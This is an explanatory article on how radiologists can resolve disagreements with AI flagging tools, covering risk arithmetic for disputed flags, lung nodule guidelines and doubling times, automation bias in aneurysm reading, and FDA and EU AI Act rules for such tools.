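Of 100,000 women, 800 have cancer and 99,200 don't. The AI flags 720 of those with cancer and 9,920 of those without. If the radiologist's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the radiologist misses 15% of the 720 cancers, which is 108, and correctly clears 95% of the 9,920 healthy women, which is 9,424. Among all the women whom the AI flags and the radiologist clears, the risk of cancer is

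108 ÷ (108 + 9,424) = 0.011, or about 1.1%.

The risk was 0.8% at the start and 6.8% after a flag alone. With the radiologist's negative reading, it falls to slightly above 0.8%.

The radiologist's and the AI's errors are usually related, because the same faint tumour or dense breast tissue can mislead both. The table shows the extremes. The AI misses 80 cancers and the radiologist misses 120, so they can have at most 80 missed cancers in common. If they both miss those 80, the AI flags only 40 of the cancers that the radiologist misses. The radiologist also wrongly suspects cancer in 4,960 healthy women. If the AI flags all of those women too, the radiologist has only 4,960 other false AI flags to clear.

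| Overlap between the errors | Flagged and cleared, with cancer | Flagged and cleared, healthy | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 108 | 9,424 | 1.1% |
| As many shared misses as possible | 40 | 9,424 | 0.4% |
| As many shared false alarms as possible | 108 | 4,960 | 2.1% |
| Both | 40 | 4,960 | 0.8% |

If the radiologist and the AI tend to miss the same cancers, a disputed flag is less likely to be cancer, because the AI finds few cancers that the radiologist has overlooked. But it is then more dangerous to rely on their agreement that a scan is clear. They both miss 12 cancers if their errors are unrelated, and 80 if they share as many misses as possible. No rule for settling disagreements would find any of those 80. If they tend to raise the same false alarms, a disputed flag is more likely to be cancer, because the radiologist would have been suspicious too if the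 flag had one of the usual harmless causes.

A hospital can replace these assumptions with its own results by following up a large number of rejected flags and counting how many of the patients turn out to have the disease.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a simpler way to combine the two opinions, a "peer model" that adds the clinician's and the algorithm's probabilities for each diagnosis and rescales the totals. With only two possible answers, cancer or no cancer, this is the same as taking the average. The risk is 6.8% given only the AI's flag and 0.13% given only the radiologist's negative reading, so the average is about 3.4%. That is three times the correct figure if the AI's and the radiologist's errors are unrelated, and too high even for the worst case in the table.

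Suppose that, in the same example, a second radiologist, as accurate as the first, reads the 9,532 disputed cases, and all the errors are unrelated. This radiologist would find 563 cases suspicious, and 16% of those women would have cancer. Among the rest, the risk of cancer would drop to about 0.2%. In practice, the second radiologist will tend to miss the same cancers as the first. If the second missed 62% of the cancers that the first had missed, as in Strasbourg, the risk after two negative readings would still be about 0.7%.

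### A procedure for disputed flags

These steps cover most cases in which the AI flags something that the radiologist would have reported as normal. They don't favor either one at the outset.

1. Look again at the marked spot and at any earlier images. On a CT scan, this means scrolling through the neighbouring slices. The radiologist should also glance at the area around the box, since the AI may be responding to something just outside it.
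2. Decide what the dispute is about. The radiologist may see nothing at the spot, may see something but consider it harmless, or may agree about the finding but not about what to do next.
3. Check for known failures. These include the wrong patient, missing images, a type of patient on whom nobody has tested the tool, and harmless structures that it often marks. The scanner matters too. Only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's mammography tool came from Siemens machines, for example.
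4. Weigh both possible errors. If a programme considers one missed cancer as bad as 50 needless recalls, it should recall a woman when her risk is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. The average disputed flag in the example above, at 1.1%, would not justify a recall. A type of flag that proves right in one case out of 26 would.
5. If the answer is still unclear and a mistake could do serious harm, ask a second reader or order a further test. The second reader should form an opinion before hearing the first one's.
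6. Record the decision and the reason for it in a few words, such as "vessel on neighbouring slices" or "unchanged since 2022".

The kind of dispute determines which of the two options in the fifth step is more useful. If the radiologist sees nothing, a second reader may notice what the first missed. If both readers can see a spot but can't tell what it is, a third opinion on the same image may add little, and another kind of scan, or a repeat scan after some months, will often help more. If the dispute is about treatment, as in Dr Parker's case, the decision belongs with the patient and the doctor in charge of their care.

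Most flags should be resolved at the first step. A radiologist who recognises the flagged spot as a blood vessel, for example, doesn't need to call a colleague. A hospital with only one radiologist may need to arrange second readings with another hospital. Where a delay is dangerous, as with a suspected bleed in the brain, someone has to be available to give a second opinion within minutes.

In the emergency department, the radiologist looks again at the seven-millimetre spot and finds that it doesn't continue as a vessel on the neighbouring slices. The radiologist now agrees that it is a nodule, but neither the AI's box nor a colleague's opinion can establish whether it is cancer, and the patient has no earlier scan for comparison. Doctors have published guidelines for choosing the next step, based mainly on the nodule's size and appearance and the patient's risk.

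### When the radiologist sees something and the AI does not

If the radiologist suspects cancer and the AI raises no flag, the radiologist can examine and measure the finding and show it to a colleague. The missing flag is harder to interpret, because the analysis may have failed or the tool may not be designed to detect this kind of abnormality. For example, a lung nodule detector will not flag a broken rib.

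Even when the tool is designed to detect a disease, the lack of a flag doesn't rule that disease out. In the study by Warren and colleagues, human readers found cancer in 352 women at screening, but Google's tool put no box on the mammograms of about 20 of them.

In the earlier example, when the radiologist suspects cancer, the risk is about 12% before anyone looks at the AI's result. If the AI raises no flag and its errors are unrelated to the radiologist's, the risk falls to 68 ÷ (68 + 4,464), or 1.5%. This figure can mislead because it is even more sensitive to shared errors than the one for rejected flags. If the radiologist misses every cancer that the AI misses, the risk is zero. If the AI flags every healthy woman whom the radiologist wrongly suspects, the risk is 100%. A hospital that has not measured how often the radiologist and the AI make the same errors should not use the 1.5%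 figure to reassure anyone.

Readers are also likely to give the AI's silence too much weight, as the eye-tracking experiment with British screening readers suggests.

A radiologist who sees something suspicious that the AI did not flag should first confirm that the analysis finished and that the tool looks for this kind of finding. If both are true, the missing flag is a reason to look again, because radiologists raise false alarms too. If the finding still looks suspicious, the radiologist should follow it up as they would without the AI. In a double-reading programme where the AI has replaced the second reader, the case should go to arbitration, and the arbitrators should judge the finding on the image before they learn that the AI did not flag it.

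## Handling small and ambiguous lesions

Disputes over small lesions are hard to settle because the scan contains little information about them. A chest CT image is usually 512 pixels across. If it covers 35 centimetres, each pixel is about 0.7 millimetres wide, so a five-millimetre nodule is about seven pixels across. If slices are one millimetre thick, the nodule appears on about five slices. Many of its pixels lie on the edge and contain a mixture of nodule and air, which blurs the outline. If slices are five millimetres thick, the nodule may appear on only one or two, so a reader can't easily follow it from slice to slice to see whether it is a vessel.

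Many harmless structures look like nodules at this size. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (2026), Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues ran two commercial detectors on 102 routine chest scans with five-millimetre slices. The false marks included forks in blood vessels, the joint between a rib and the breastbone, and fluid between two lobes of the lung. Real nodules are often harmless too; they may be small lymph nodes or scars from old infections.

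Experts also disagree with each other. *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic* describes poor agreement between observers in identifying lung nodules. Agreement can be much better when the software has already marked a spot and everyone uses the same definitions. In Innsbruck, Jöbstl and colleagues had two radiologists judge 265 marks using strict criteria for benign nodules, and the radiologists differed on only 16. Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, cite evidence that measurements also vary substantially between readers, and even when the same reader measures twice.

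Doctors rarely biopsy small nodules, so researchers usually have to treat expert consensus as the truth. In Watanabe's study, two radiologists set the reference standard, and one of them could see the marks made by the AI systems and the radiologists being tested. If the AI systems and all the radiologists overlooked a nodule, the study could not count it as missed.

Expert consensus can leave out many cases that individual experts find suspicious. In the Swiss study *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists reviewed the screening mammograms of 119 women who later had interval cancers, mixed with those of healthy women. At least one radiologist rated 79 of the 119 suspicious, but together they classed only 37 as potentially missed cancers. A test that relied on their consensus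 would have counted the other 82 as healthy.

The AI gave 11 of those 82 mammograms (13.4%) a score of 50 or more out of 100. The same percentage of a comparison group without breast cancer scored that high, so the scores are weak evidence that the AI found cancers the experts couldn't see.

### Whether something is there and whether it matters

When an AI flags a small spot, the radiologist may doubt that it is a nodule, or accept that it is one but consider it harmless. Current tools are better at identifying nodules than at judging whether they are harmless. *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment* measured how well AI output matched radiology reports using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For two of the tools, kappa was 0.95 for the nodule's location but only 0.46 for its type.

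*Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence models for pulmonary nodule classification* compared the classifications made by three commercial products with tissue examination results. The products had moderate sensitivity and low specificity, and one could not classify most of the nodules as benign or malignant. Nodules under eight millimetres are especially difficult to diagnose because they lack clear features and biopsies often fail.

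Even a correct diagnosis of cancer may not help the patient. Overdiagnosis, unlike a false alarm, finds a real disease, but one that would never have caused symptoms or shortened the person's life. If a cancer doubles in volume every 600 days, growing from five millimetres to three centimetres across takes almost 13 years, because its volume has to increase 216 times, or nearly eight doublings. A 50-year-old may well live long enough for it to do harm, but an 85-year-old with heart failure probably won't. Doctors usually can't tell which patients they have overdiagnosed, so some people have surgery they didn't need.

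Jöbstl and colleagues warn that reporting based on AI alone could lead to overdiagnosis, because all three products they tested marked more harmless or nonexistent nodules than nodules that needed work-up. Most of the harm would be needless follow-up rather than overdiagnosis in the strict sense, since a harmless calcified nodule isn't cancer. But doctors who follow more small nodules are also likely to find more slow-growing cancers.

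Guidelines already make some allowance for this. The American College of Radiology's *Lung-RADS 2022* (2022), a classification system for lung cancer screening, recommends no extra scans for ground-glass nodules (hazy patches without a solid part) under three centimetres. The person waits until the next yearly scan, even if the nodule is growing.

### Current size thresholds

Guidelines rely heavily on size because larger nodules are more likely to be cancer. The Fleischner Society, an international group of chest imaging specialists, publishes the best-known rules for nodules found by chance. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Management of Incidental Pulmonary Nodules Detected on Computed Tomography Images* (2017) summarises them. British hospitals follow the British Thoracic Society's *BTS Guidelines for the Investigation and Management of Pulmonary Nodules* (Callister, Baldwin and colleagues,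 2015).

These are still the current editions. *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* (November 2025) names the 2017 Fleischner guidelines as the latest, and *Lung-RADS v2022 Update* (2025) does the same for the American screening system. *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic* (September 2026) says the BTS guidelines still govern UK practice.

The table covers a single solid nodule on a first scan.

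| Size | Fleischner, low-risk patient | Fleischner, high-risk patient | BTS | Lung-RADS (screening only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 mm | No routine follow-up | Optional CT at 12 months | No follow-up | Next yearly scan |
| 5 to under 6 mm | No routine follow-up | Optional CT at 12 months | CT at 1 year | Next yearly scan |
| 6 to under 8 mm | CT at 6–12 months, then consider another at 18–24 months | CT at 6–12 months and again at 18–24 months | CT at 3 months and 1 year | CT at 6 months |
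| 8 mm or more | Consider CT, PET-CT or biopsy at 3 months | The same | Calculate the cancer risk, then repeat CT if it is under 10% or PET-CT if it is higher | CT at 3 months, possibly with PET-CT; from 15 mm, further tests without waiting |

(PET-CT shows how actively tissue takes up a radioactive form of sugar. Fleischner puts a nodule of exactly 8 mm in the group below.)

According to the Massachusetts summary, the risk of cancer is well below 1% for nodules under six millimetres, even in high-risk patients. It is about 0.5% to 2% for nodules of six to eight millimetres and about 3% at eight millimetres. *Biomarkers for Lung Nodule Risk Stratification* puts the risk for the smallest nodules slightly higher, at about 1%.

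The guidelines also measure size differently. Fleischner and Lung-RADS average the long and short diameters, while the BTS uses the longest, so a 6.4 by 5.0 millimetre nodule counts as 5.7 millimetres under Fleischner and Lung-RADS but 6.4 under the BTS. The BTS prefers volume to diameter where software can measure it, and recommends no follow-up below 80 cubic millimetres. A spherical five-millimetre nodule has a volume of about 65 cubic millimetres, so it needs no follow-up if measured by volume but a scan at one year if measured by diameter.

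The choice of software can therefore change the recommendation. When Jöbstl and colleagues applied the BTS rules to each product's measurements, 14.3% of one product's nodules qualified for a one-year scan, compared with 5.5% of another's. The BTS range for that recommendation, five to six millimetres, is barely wider than a pixel. Under the Fleischner rules, which have no such narrow range, the products did not differ significantly. But those rules applied to fewer than three in ten of the nodules, largely because many of the patients had cancer.

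For the seven-millimetre nodule in the emergency department, Fleischner recommends another scan in six to twelve months, and the BTS recommends scans at three months and one year. If the patient's cough suggests an infection, the Fleischner rules don't apply, and the Massachusetts hospital's chart recommends a scan within four to six weeks and follow-up until the nodule clears.

### How well AI finds small nodules

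AI helps radiologists find more small nodules, although the best figures broken down by nodule size come from older software. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) combined studies published between 2010 and 2022. With AI, radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 16 percentage points for the smallest nodules (95% confidence interval 7 to 25) and by 13.5 points for medium ones (7 to 20). Each estimate comes from three studies, which divided the sizes differently. The "small" group combined results for nodules of three to six millimetres with results for all nodules of three millimetres or more. The figures are good evidence that AI helps, but not that it helps more with smaller nodules.

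False marks increased in four of the five studies that counted them, by between 0.05 and 1.86 per scan.

Newer products still produce many false marks when used alone. The table shows results from Watanabe and colleagues, whose patients all had confirmed or suspected lung cancer.

| | Nodules found | False marks per scan | Marks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 90.4% | 1.61 | 66.0% |
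| Radiologist B | 94.3% | 3.56 | 47.8% |
| AI 1 | 89.2% | 5.28 | 36.9% |
| AI 2 | 80.2% | 7.97 | 25.8% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI 2, which also marks nodules of two millimetres. The researchers counted only solid nodules of at least three millimetres and ground-glass nodules of at least five, so they scored some real nodules as false marks. Thick slices probably also lowered both tools' sensitivity, since developers usually train such software on thin slices.

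Small size was not a significant factor in either tool's missed nodules. AI 1 was more likely to miss nodules near the centre of the lung, where there are many vessels, and AI 2 was more likely to miss masses of three centimetres or more. A radiologist therefore can't assume that a tool that marks tiny spots will also mark an obvious tumour.

Geppert and colleagues estimated what the extra sensitivity and false alarms would mean for lung screening. They reviewed 11 studies of six products, all with a high risk of bias. Radiologists using AI correctly identified 3 to 15 percentage points more of the people with cancer, but 6 to 8 points fewer of those without it. Suppose one million people attend screening and 0.5% of them have cancer. AI would then help to find

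0.03 to 0.15 × 5,000 = 150 to 750 more cancers

and would send

0.06 to 0.08 × 995,000 = 59,700 to 79,600 more people without cancer for repeat scans.

That is somewhere between 80 and 530 people under needless surveillance for each extra cancer found. Some of those cancers might be overdiagnosed, too.

A recent randomised trial also found that radiologists recommended more follow-up scans when they used AI. The trial included 911 people without symptoms who had low-dose chest scans during self-arranged health check-ups between May and September 2025, according to Radiology Business' *New real-world evidence supports the use of AI in lung cancer screening*. Ten chest radiologists read 447 scans with AI and 464 without, and reported only nodules of at least four millimetres that contained no calcium, according to AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation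 time*. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026) reports a detection rate of 52.9% with AI and 32.6% without.

No one in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer during the reported follow-up. Follow-up had lasted only about a year and a group of this size would contain few cancers, so this result does not show that all the extra nodules were harmless. So far, though, the trial has shown more surveillance and no benefit from it.

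AI also misses nodules that need work-up. In Innsbruck, at least one of the three products missed 102 such nodules that another product had found. Depending on the product, 41% to 57% of the missed nodules had an estimated cancer risk of at least 10%.

### How fast a nodule is growing

Growth is often the best clue to whether a small nodule matters. Doctors express it as the volume doubling time, which is how long the nodule takes to double in volume at its current rate:

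doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln(V₂/V₁)

Here t is the number of days between two scans, V₁ and V₂ are the volumes on the first and second scans, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula divides t by the number of times the volume doubled between the scans, which is ln(V₂/V₁) / ln 2.

Suppose a round nodule grows from 5 to 6 millimetres in 180 days. The volume of a sphere is π/6 times the cube of its diameter, so the nodule has grown from 65.4 to 113.1 cubic millimetres, an increase of 73%. The doubling time is

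180 × 0.693 / ln(1.728) = 124.8 / 0.547 = 228 days.

The BTS guidelines recommend further tests, such as a biopsy, if the doubling time is under 400 days. Between 400 and 600 days, they suggest yearly scans or a biopsy, depending on the patient's preference. Above 600 days, the doctor can consider ending follow-up.

Lung-RADS would treat the same nodule differently. It defines growth as an increase of more than 1.5 millimetres in average diameter within 12 months, so an increase from 5 to 6 millimetres doesn't count. But the nodule has reached the 6-millimetre threshold, so it moves into the category that calls for another scan in six months.

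Small errors in diameter greatly change the doubling time, because cubing the diameter magnifies them. The table shows the effect of an error of half a millimetre, which is less than a pixel, in one or both of two measurements of 5 and 6 millimetres.

| True first diameter | True second diameter | Increase in volume | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 mm | 6.0 mm | 73% | 228 days |
| 5.0 mm | 5.5 mm | 33% | 436 days |
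| 5.0 mm | 6.5 mm | 120% | 159 days |
| 5.5 mm | 5.5 mm | None | No growth |
| 4.5 mm | 6.5 mm | 201% | 113 days |
| 5.5 mm | 6.5 mm | 65% | 249 days |

A single error of half a millimetre on the second scan can move the nodule across the 400-day line. Two errors in opposite directions can make a stable nodule look like a fast-growing cancer. In the last row, both measurements were too small by the same amount, which hardly changes the result. Hospitals should therefore measure both scans with the same version of the same software, and remeasure the old scan if the software has changed.

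The BTS counts a volume increase of 25% as significant growth. For a five-millimetre nodule, that adds only 0.4 millimetres to the diameter, which is less than the measurement error in the table. Measuring volume directly helps because the software uses the nodule's whole outline instead of one or two lines across it. But the outline can be wrong, especially where the nodule touches a vessel or the lining of the lung.

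In the Innsbruck study, the median doubling time was 329 days with one product, 381 with another and 1,106 with the third. Under the BTS rules, follow-up could end for 17% of the growing nodules measured by the first product and 74% of those measured by the third. The products did not all measure the same nodules, and each figure comes from only about 30 nodules, so some of the difference may not be due to the software. The difference is still large enough that a radiologist shouldn't accept a calculated doubling time without checking the outlines on both scans.

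Waiting longer between scans reduces the effect of a measurement error. If the nodule in the example keeps growing at the same rate, it will measure about 7.2 millimetres after a year. An error of half a millimetre on that second scan would give a doubling time between 193 and 283 days, well under 400.

### What a second scan settles and what waiting costs

An explanation of why the AI flagged a nodule is based on the scan the radiologist has already seen. It might show that the AI responded to a spiky edge, for example, but many small nodules have no feature that separates benign from malignant. In the Dutch study of nodule output, radiologists who saw a list of features changed their assessments about as often as those who didn't. A later scan adds new evidence, however the AI or the radiologist assessed the first one.

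If the nodule has disappeared, it was probably an infection or inflammation. If it is solid and its volume has changed by less than 25% after a year, the BTS recommends ending follow-up. Doctors who measure only its diameter should follow it for two years. If the nodule has clearly grown, doctors have a reason for further tests that doesn't depend on the AI's score, though growth does not prove cancer. Ground-glass nodules can grow so slowly that the Fleischner Society recommends following those of six millimetres or more for five years.

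More than half of the nodules that Jöbstl and colleagues could compare on two scans had shrunk. This isn't typical of patients whose nodules were found by chance, because about 70% of the people in the study had a history of cancer, and treatment may have shrunk many of the nodules.

Waiting is possible because a small nodule is rarely urgent, unlike an embolism in a patient who is getting worse. But the patient may worry for months, and each scan costs money and exposes them to radiation, although low-dose scans use less. If the risk of cancer is 0.5%, 200 people go through this for each one who has cancer.

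Waiting delays that person's treatment. A cancer that doubles in volume every 228 days would grow from 5 to 7.2 millimetres in a year, which is still small, but the same delay would matter more for a larger or faster-growing tumour. AuntMinnie's *Shorter follow-up for lung lesions equals better outcomes* describes a study of the Lung-RADS category that calls for a scan at six months. The study concluded that patients should have the scan at six months or earlier.

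Waiting also fails if nobody arranges the next scan. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) cites American studies in which two out of three patients with nodules found by chance did not receive appropriate follow-up. An AI that finds more nodules can make this worse if the hospital doesn't have enough staff to track them. The PINPOINT trial, at six European hospitals, therefore combined nodule detection software with an online system in which one person tracks each patient's referrals and scans.

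### False flags on brain arteries

A false flag can lead to a needless follow-up scan. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested this with brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst and bleed dangerously. About 2% of people have one. Many are a few millimetres wide and look much like the bends and branches of normal arteries.

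Nine radiologists in Munich each read 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with a commercial AI tool and once without, at least four weeks apart. Three were trainees with at most a year's experience of brain imaging, three were qualified radiologists, and three were qualified brain-imaging specialists. Ten scans had at least one false flag, and the other ten had only correct flags. The false flags were on five looping vessels, three funnel-shaped widenings where a branch begins, and two tiny side branches. Before they started, the readers saw five examples where the tool was correct, which the researchers chose partly to build trust in it. In the AI sessions, the readers looked at the AI's marks before the original images.

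The readers rated each section of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The table shows how often they rated the falsely flagged sections 1, which the researchers call "unremarkable", and how often they recommended a follow-up MRI. Each group made 30 assessments with AI and 30 without.

| Readers | "Unremarkable", no AI | "Unremarkable", with AI | Follow-up MRI, no AI | Follow-up MRI, with AI |
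|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | 8 | 6 |

Only the inexperienced readers' ratings and recommendations changed significantly. Because the same readers judged the same arteries without AI, the experiment gives good evidence that the flags caused the change. But with three readers in each group, it can't show that very experienced radiologists are generally unaffected by flags. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong advice seemed to mislead even very experienced radiologists.

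The inexperienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it, or about 11 more detections across the three readers. But they also recommended 12 more unnecessary MRI scans. In ordinary practice, only about one person in 50 has an aneurysm, so there would be far more false flags for each real one. A hospital could keep much of the benefit by having an experienced colleague check a trainee's flagged findings before anyone orders another scan.

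Radiologists may act on a flag even when they doubt it. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a flagged finding for legal reasons. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear about a flagged finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with the AI.

The study also relied on the consensus of two senior specialists. They agreed on all 20 scans, but only one patient had had the more definitive test, in which doctors inject dye into the arteries and take X-rays. Some of the "harmless" variants may therefore have been small aneurysms, although the specialists' full agreement makes this less likely.

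### One 5 mm nodule in two patients

Suppose the AI flags a five-millimetre spot on each of two patients' chest scans, and the radiologist dismisses both flags. One patient is 42, has never smoked and had the scan after a car accident. The other is 68, smoked for 40 years and has emphysema, a lung disease that smoking often causes. In the *Proceedings of the International Cancer Imaging Society (ICIS) 18th Annual Teaching Course* (2018), Theresa McLoud of Massachusetts General Hospital lists older age, smoking and emphysema among the factors that raise the risk of lung cancer. A previous cancer outside the lungs and a family history of cancer also raise it.

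As in the general procedure for disputed flags, the radiologist first rechecks the spot on neighbouring slices and any earlier scans. If it continues as a tube, it is a vessel, and neither patient needs follow-up. Follow-up is also unnecessary if it is a smooth, triangular nodule beside the lining of the lung, which is typical of a lymph node, or if it has a benign pattern of calcium. These checks take less than a minute and would resolve many disputes.

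If the spot turns out to be an ordinary solid nodule, the disagreement about whether something is there is settled, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the nodule matters. The radiologist should measure it by hand, because a true size of six millimetres would change the advice for both patients.

For the 42-year-old, Fleischner recommends no routine follow-up. If we assume a plausible 0.2% chance of cancer, 500 such patients would need a scan to find one cancer. The radiologist's decision to do nothing therefore stands, even though the AI was right that there was a nodule. There would be little point in asking a colleague whether the spot is a nodule or a vessel, or in getting a better explanation from the AI, since the patient would need no follow-up either way.

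In a British hospital, follow-up depends more on how the lesion is measured. The British Thoracic Society recommends no follow-up if the software reliably measures a volume below 80 cubic millimetres, but a scan after a year if the hospital has only the diameter.

Under the Fleischner guidelines, a scan at 12 months is optional for the 68-year-old. A spiky edge or a position in the upper lobe would be a reason to order one. If the chance of cancer is 0.8%, again an assumed figure, one scan in 125 would find a cancer. Many patients would accept a low-dose scan for that, but someone with a serious illness who could not have lung surgery might reasonably decline. If the radiologist thinks the spot is a vessel but isn't sure, it is worth asking a second reader for this patient, because the answer could change the follow-up. The BTS rules are the same for both patients at this size, because they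 use a risk calculation only from eight millimetres.

Other circumstances could change the plan for the older patient:

- If the scan was the patient's first in a screening programme, Lung-RADS recommends waiting for the next yearly scan, so following the nodule requires no extra visit.
- If an earlier screening scan shows that the nodule is new, Lung-RADS recommends a scan in six months.
- If the patient has had cancer in the past five years, the Fleischner rules don't apply, and the Massachusetts chart suggests scans at 3, 6, 12 and 24 months.

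Suppose the older patient has the optional scan after a year. If the nodule now measures seven millimetres, its doubling time is about 251 days, and the BTS recommends further tests. If it still measures five, the BTS recommends ending follow-up when the hospital has measured its volume, or scanning once more a year later when it has only the diameter. If it measures 5.4 millimetres, its volume has increased by 26%, but the doubling time is about three years and the change is small enough to be a measurement error. The doctor and patient then have to choose between ending follow-up and having another scan.

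## Meeting legal duties and recording disagreements

A hospital that follows up a disputed nodule, or decides not to, may later have to justify the decision to the patient, a regulator or a court. The main rules in the United States and the European Union call for tested performance, clear instructions and competent oversight, but not for a full explanation of each flag. These rules apply mostly to the companies that make flagging tools, while lawsuits over missed findings tend to be against radiologists and hospitals.

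### Why software that analyses images is a medical device

A US law passed in 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals from the body.
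2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A flagging tool fails the first criterion because it analyses images, and explaining its flags better would not change that. The guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces, specifically mentions software that determines the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that only turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a recommendation. If the program also produced the findings by analysing the scan, the rules would apply. According to the American College of Radiology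 (ACR), they generally also cover online services that interpret images directly for consumers.

The fourth criterion still shows what the FDA thinks a professional needs to judge a recommendation. The software or its labelling should state its purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. It should describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the software, which data they used and how well it performed, and identify any groups in which its accuracy varies or is unknown. For each patient, it should point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The FDA also wants developers to put the most relevant details first to avoid information overload.

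Software for urgent decisions cannot meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias.

Most of this information is partial explanation. The FDA thinks it helps professionals to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to a guideline, but it doesn't ask for a trace of a network's calculations. Hospitals can check a flagging tool against the list when they buy one, even though the exemption doesn't cover such tools.

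### US device types and the failed petition

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only follow general rules, class II devices also need special controls such as performance standards or monitoring after sale, and class III devices need full approval before sale. Flagging tools fall into four class II types, listed in the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025). Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, gives the abbreviations the industry uses.

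| Device type | Abbreviation | What it does | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical image analyser | CADe | Marks possible abnormalities | 892.2070 |
| Diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer | CADx | Assesses a finding, for example with a score | 892.2060 |
| Detection and diagnosis software | CADe/x | Marks findings and assesses them | 892.2090 |
| Triage and notification software | CADt | Alerts staff to urgent scans or moves them up the queue | 892.2080 |

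Before selling one of these tools, a maker normally has to submit a premarket notification, known as a 510(k). The FDA then decides whether the tool is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. It cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let experienced makers skip this step. A maker of triage software would have qualified with one earlier clearance for triage software. For the other three types, a clearance for any one of them would have been enough, so a company with a cleared detector could have sold diagnostic software without a new review. Makers would also have had to monitor their tools after sale, train users and publish information about the tools.

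Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that slow regulation keeps American patients from getting tools that are routine elsewhere. The company cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. It is especially concerned about software that looks for more than a hundred findings at once, since its own nine clearances cover only 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain scans.

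Most public comments opposed the petition. RSNA (2026), which represents over 52,000 radiologists and other imaging professionals, warned that AI can fail silently by missing a finding or misplacing a scan in the queue. It also objected that a company's good mammography model doesn't show how well its lung nodule detector will work.

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. It made three main arguments, according to Carey:

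- An earlier clearance does not show that a company can develop the next product well. Under one product code, the FDA had put every submission over several years on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of those companies already had a clearance.
- Detection and diagnosis need different tests, so experience with one does not carry over to the other.
- Radiologists cannot reliably notice when a tool has become less accurate. In breast screening, they often need a biopsy to find out whether a flag was right.

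Harrison.ai replies that if every submission ends up on hold, the FDA should re-examine its demands. Either weak submissions or excessive requirements could explain the figure, so it can't settle this alone. The company also supports a proposal to rely mainly on tests of the software alone instead of expensive studies with radiologists, arguing that clinicians routinely check AI output. The experiments with readers are a strong reason to reject that proposal. British screening readers found fewer of the cancers that AI missed when they used it than when they worked without it. A test of the software alone would have counted the AI's misses but not the readers' extra misses.

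The two sides agree more about updates. The FDA suggested that makers use predetermined change control plans, which let them describe changes in advance and then introduce them without a new submission. RSNA wants these plans to be mandatory, and wants hospitals as well as makers to be able to report problems to the FDA. Harrison.ai welcomes the plans but doubts that they will help with software that covers many findings, because the FDA would still demand the same evidence.

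### What the EU's AI Act requires of makers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems. An AI tool counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that this includes most diagnostic imaging software. Such tools must meet both the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules.

These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* now shows. The rules could change again before then. The European Commission can limit duties that duplicate the medical device rules, and in December 2025 it proposed making those rules the main framework.

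The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires a tool to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The maker's instructions must cover the tool's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". This most naturally means that a detector can comply without explaining each flag, provided that readers can interpret its boxes correctly.

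The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires makers to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. But awareness may not be enough. In the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, a video about the pitfalls of AI made no significant difference to radiologists' errors.

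Hospitals' own duties are in Article 26, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. The table compares them with the duties of makers.

| | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Explain the tool's purpose, accuracy and limits | Use the tool as instructed |
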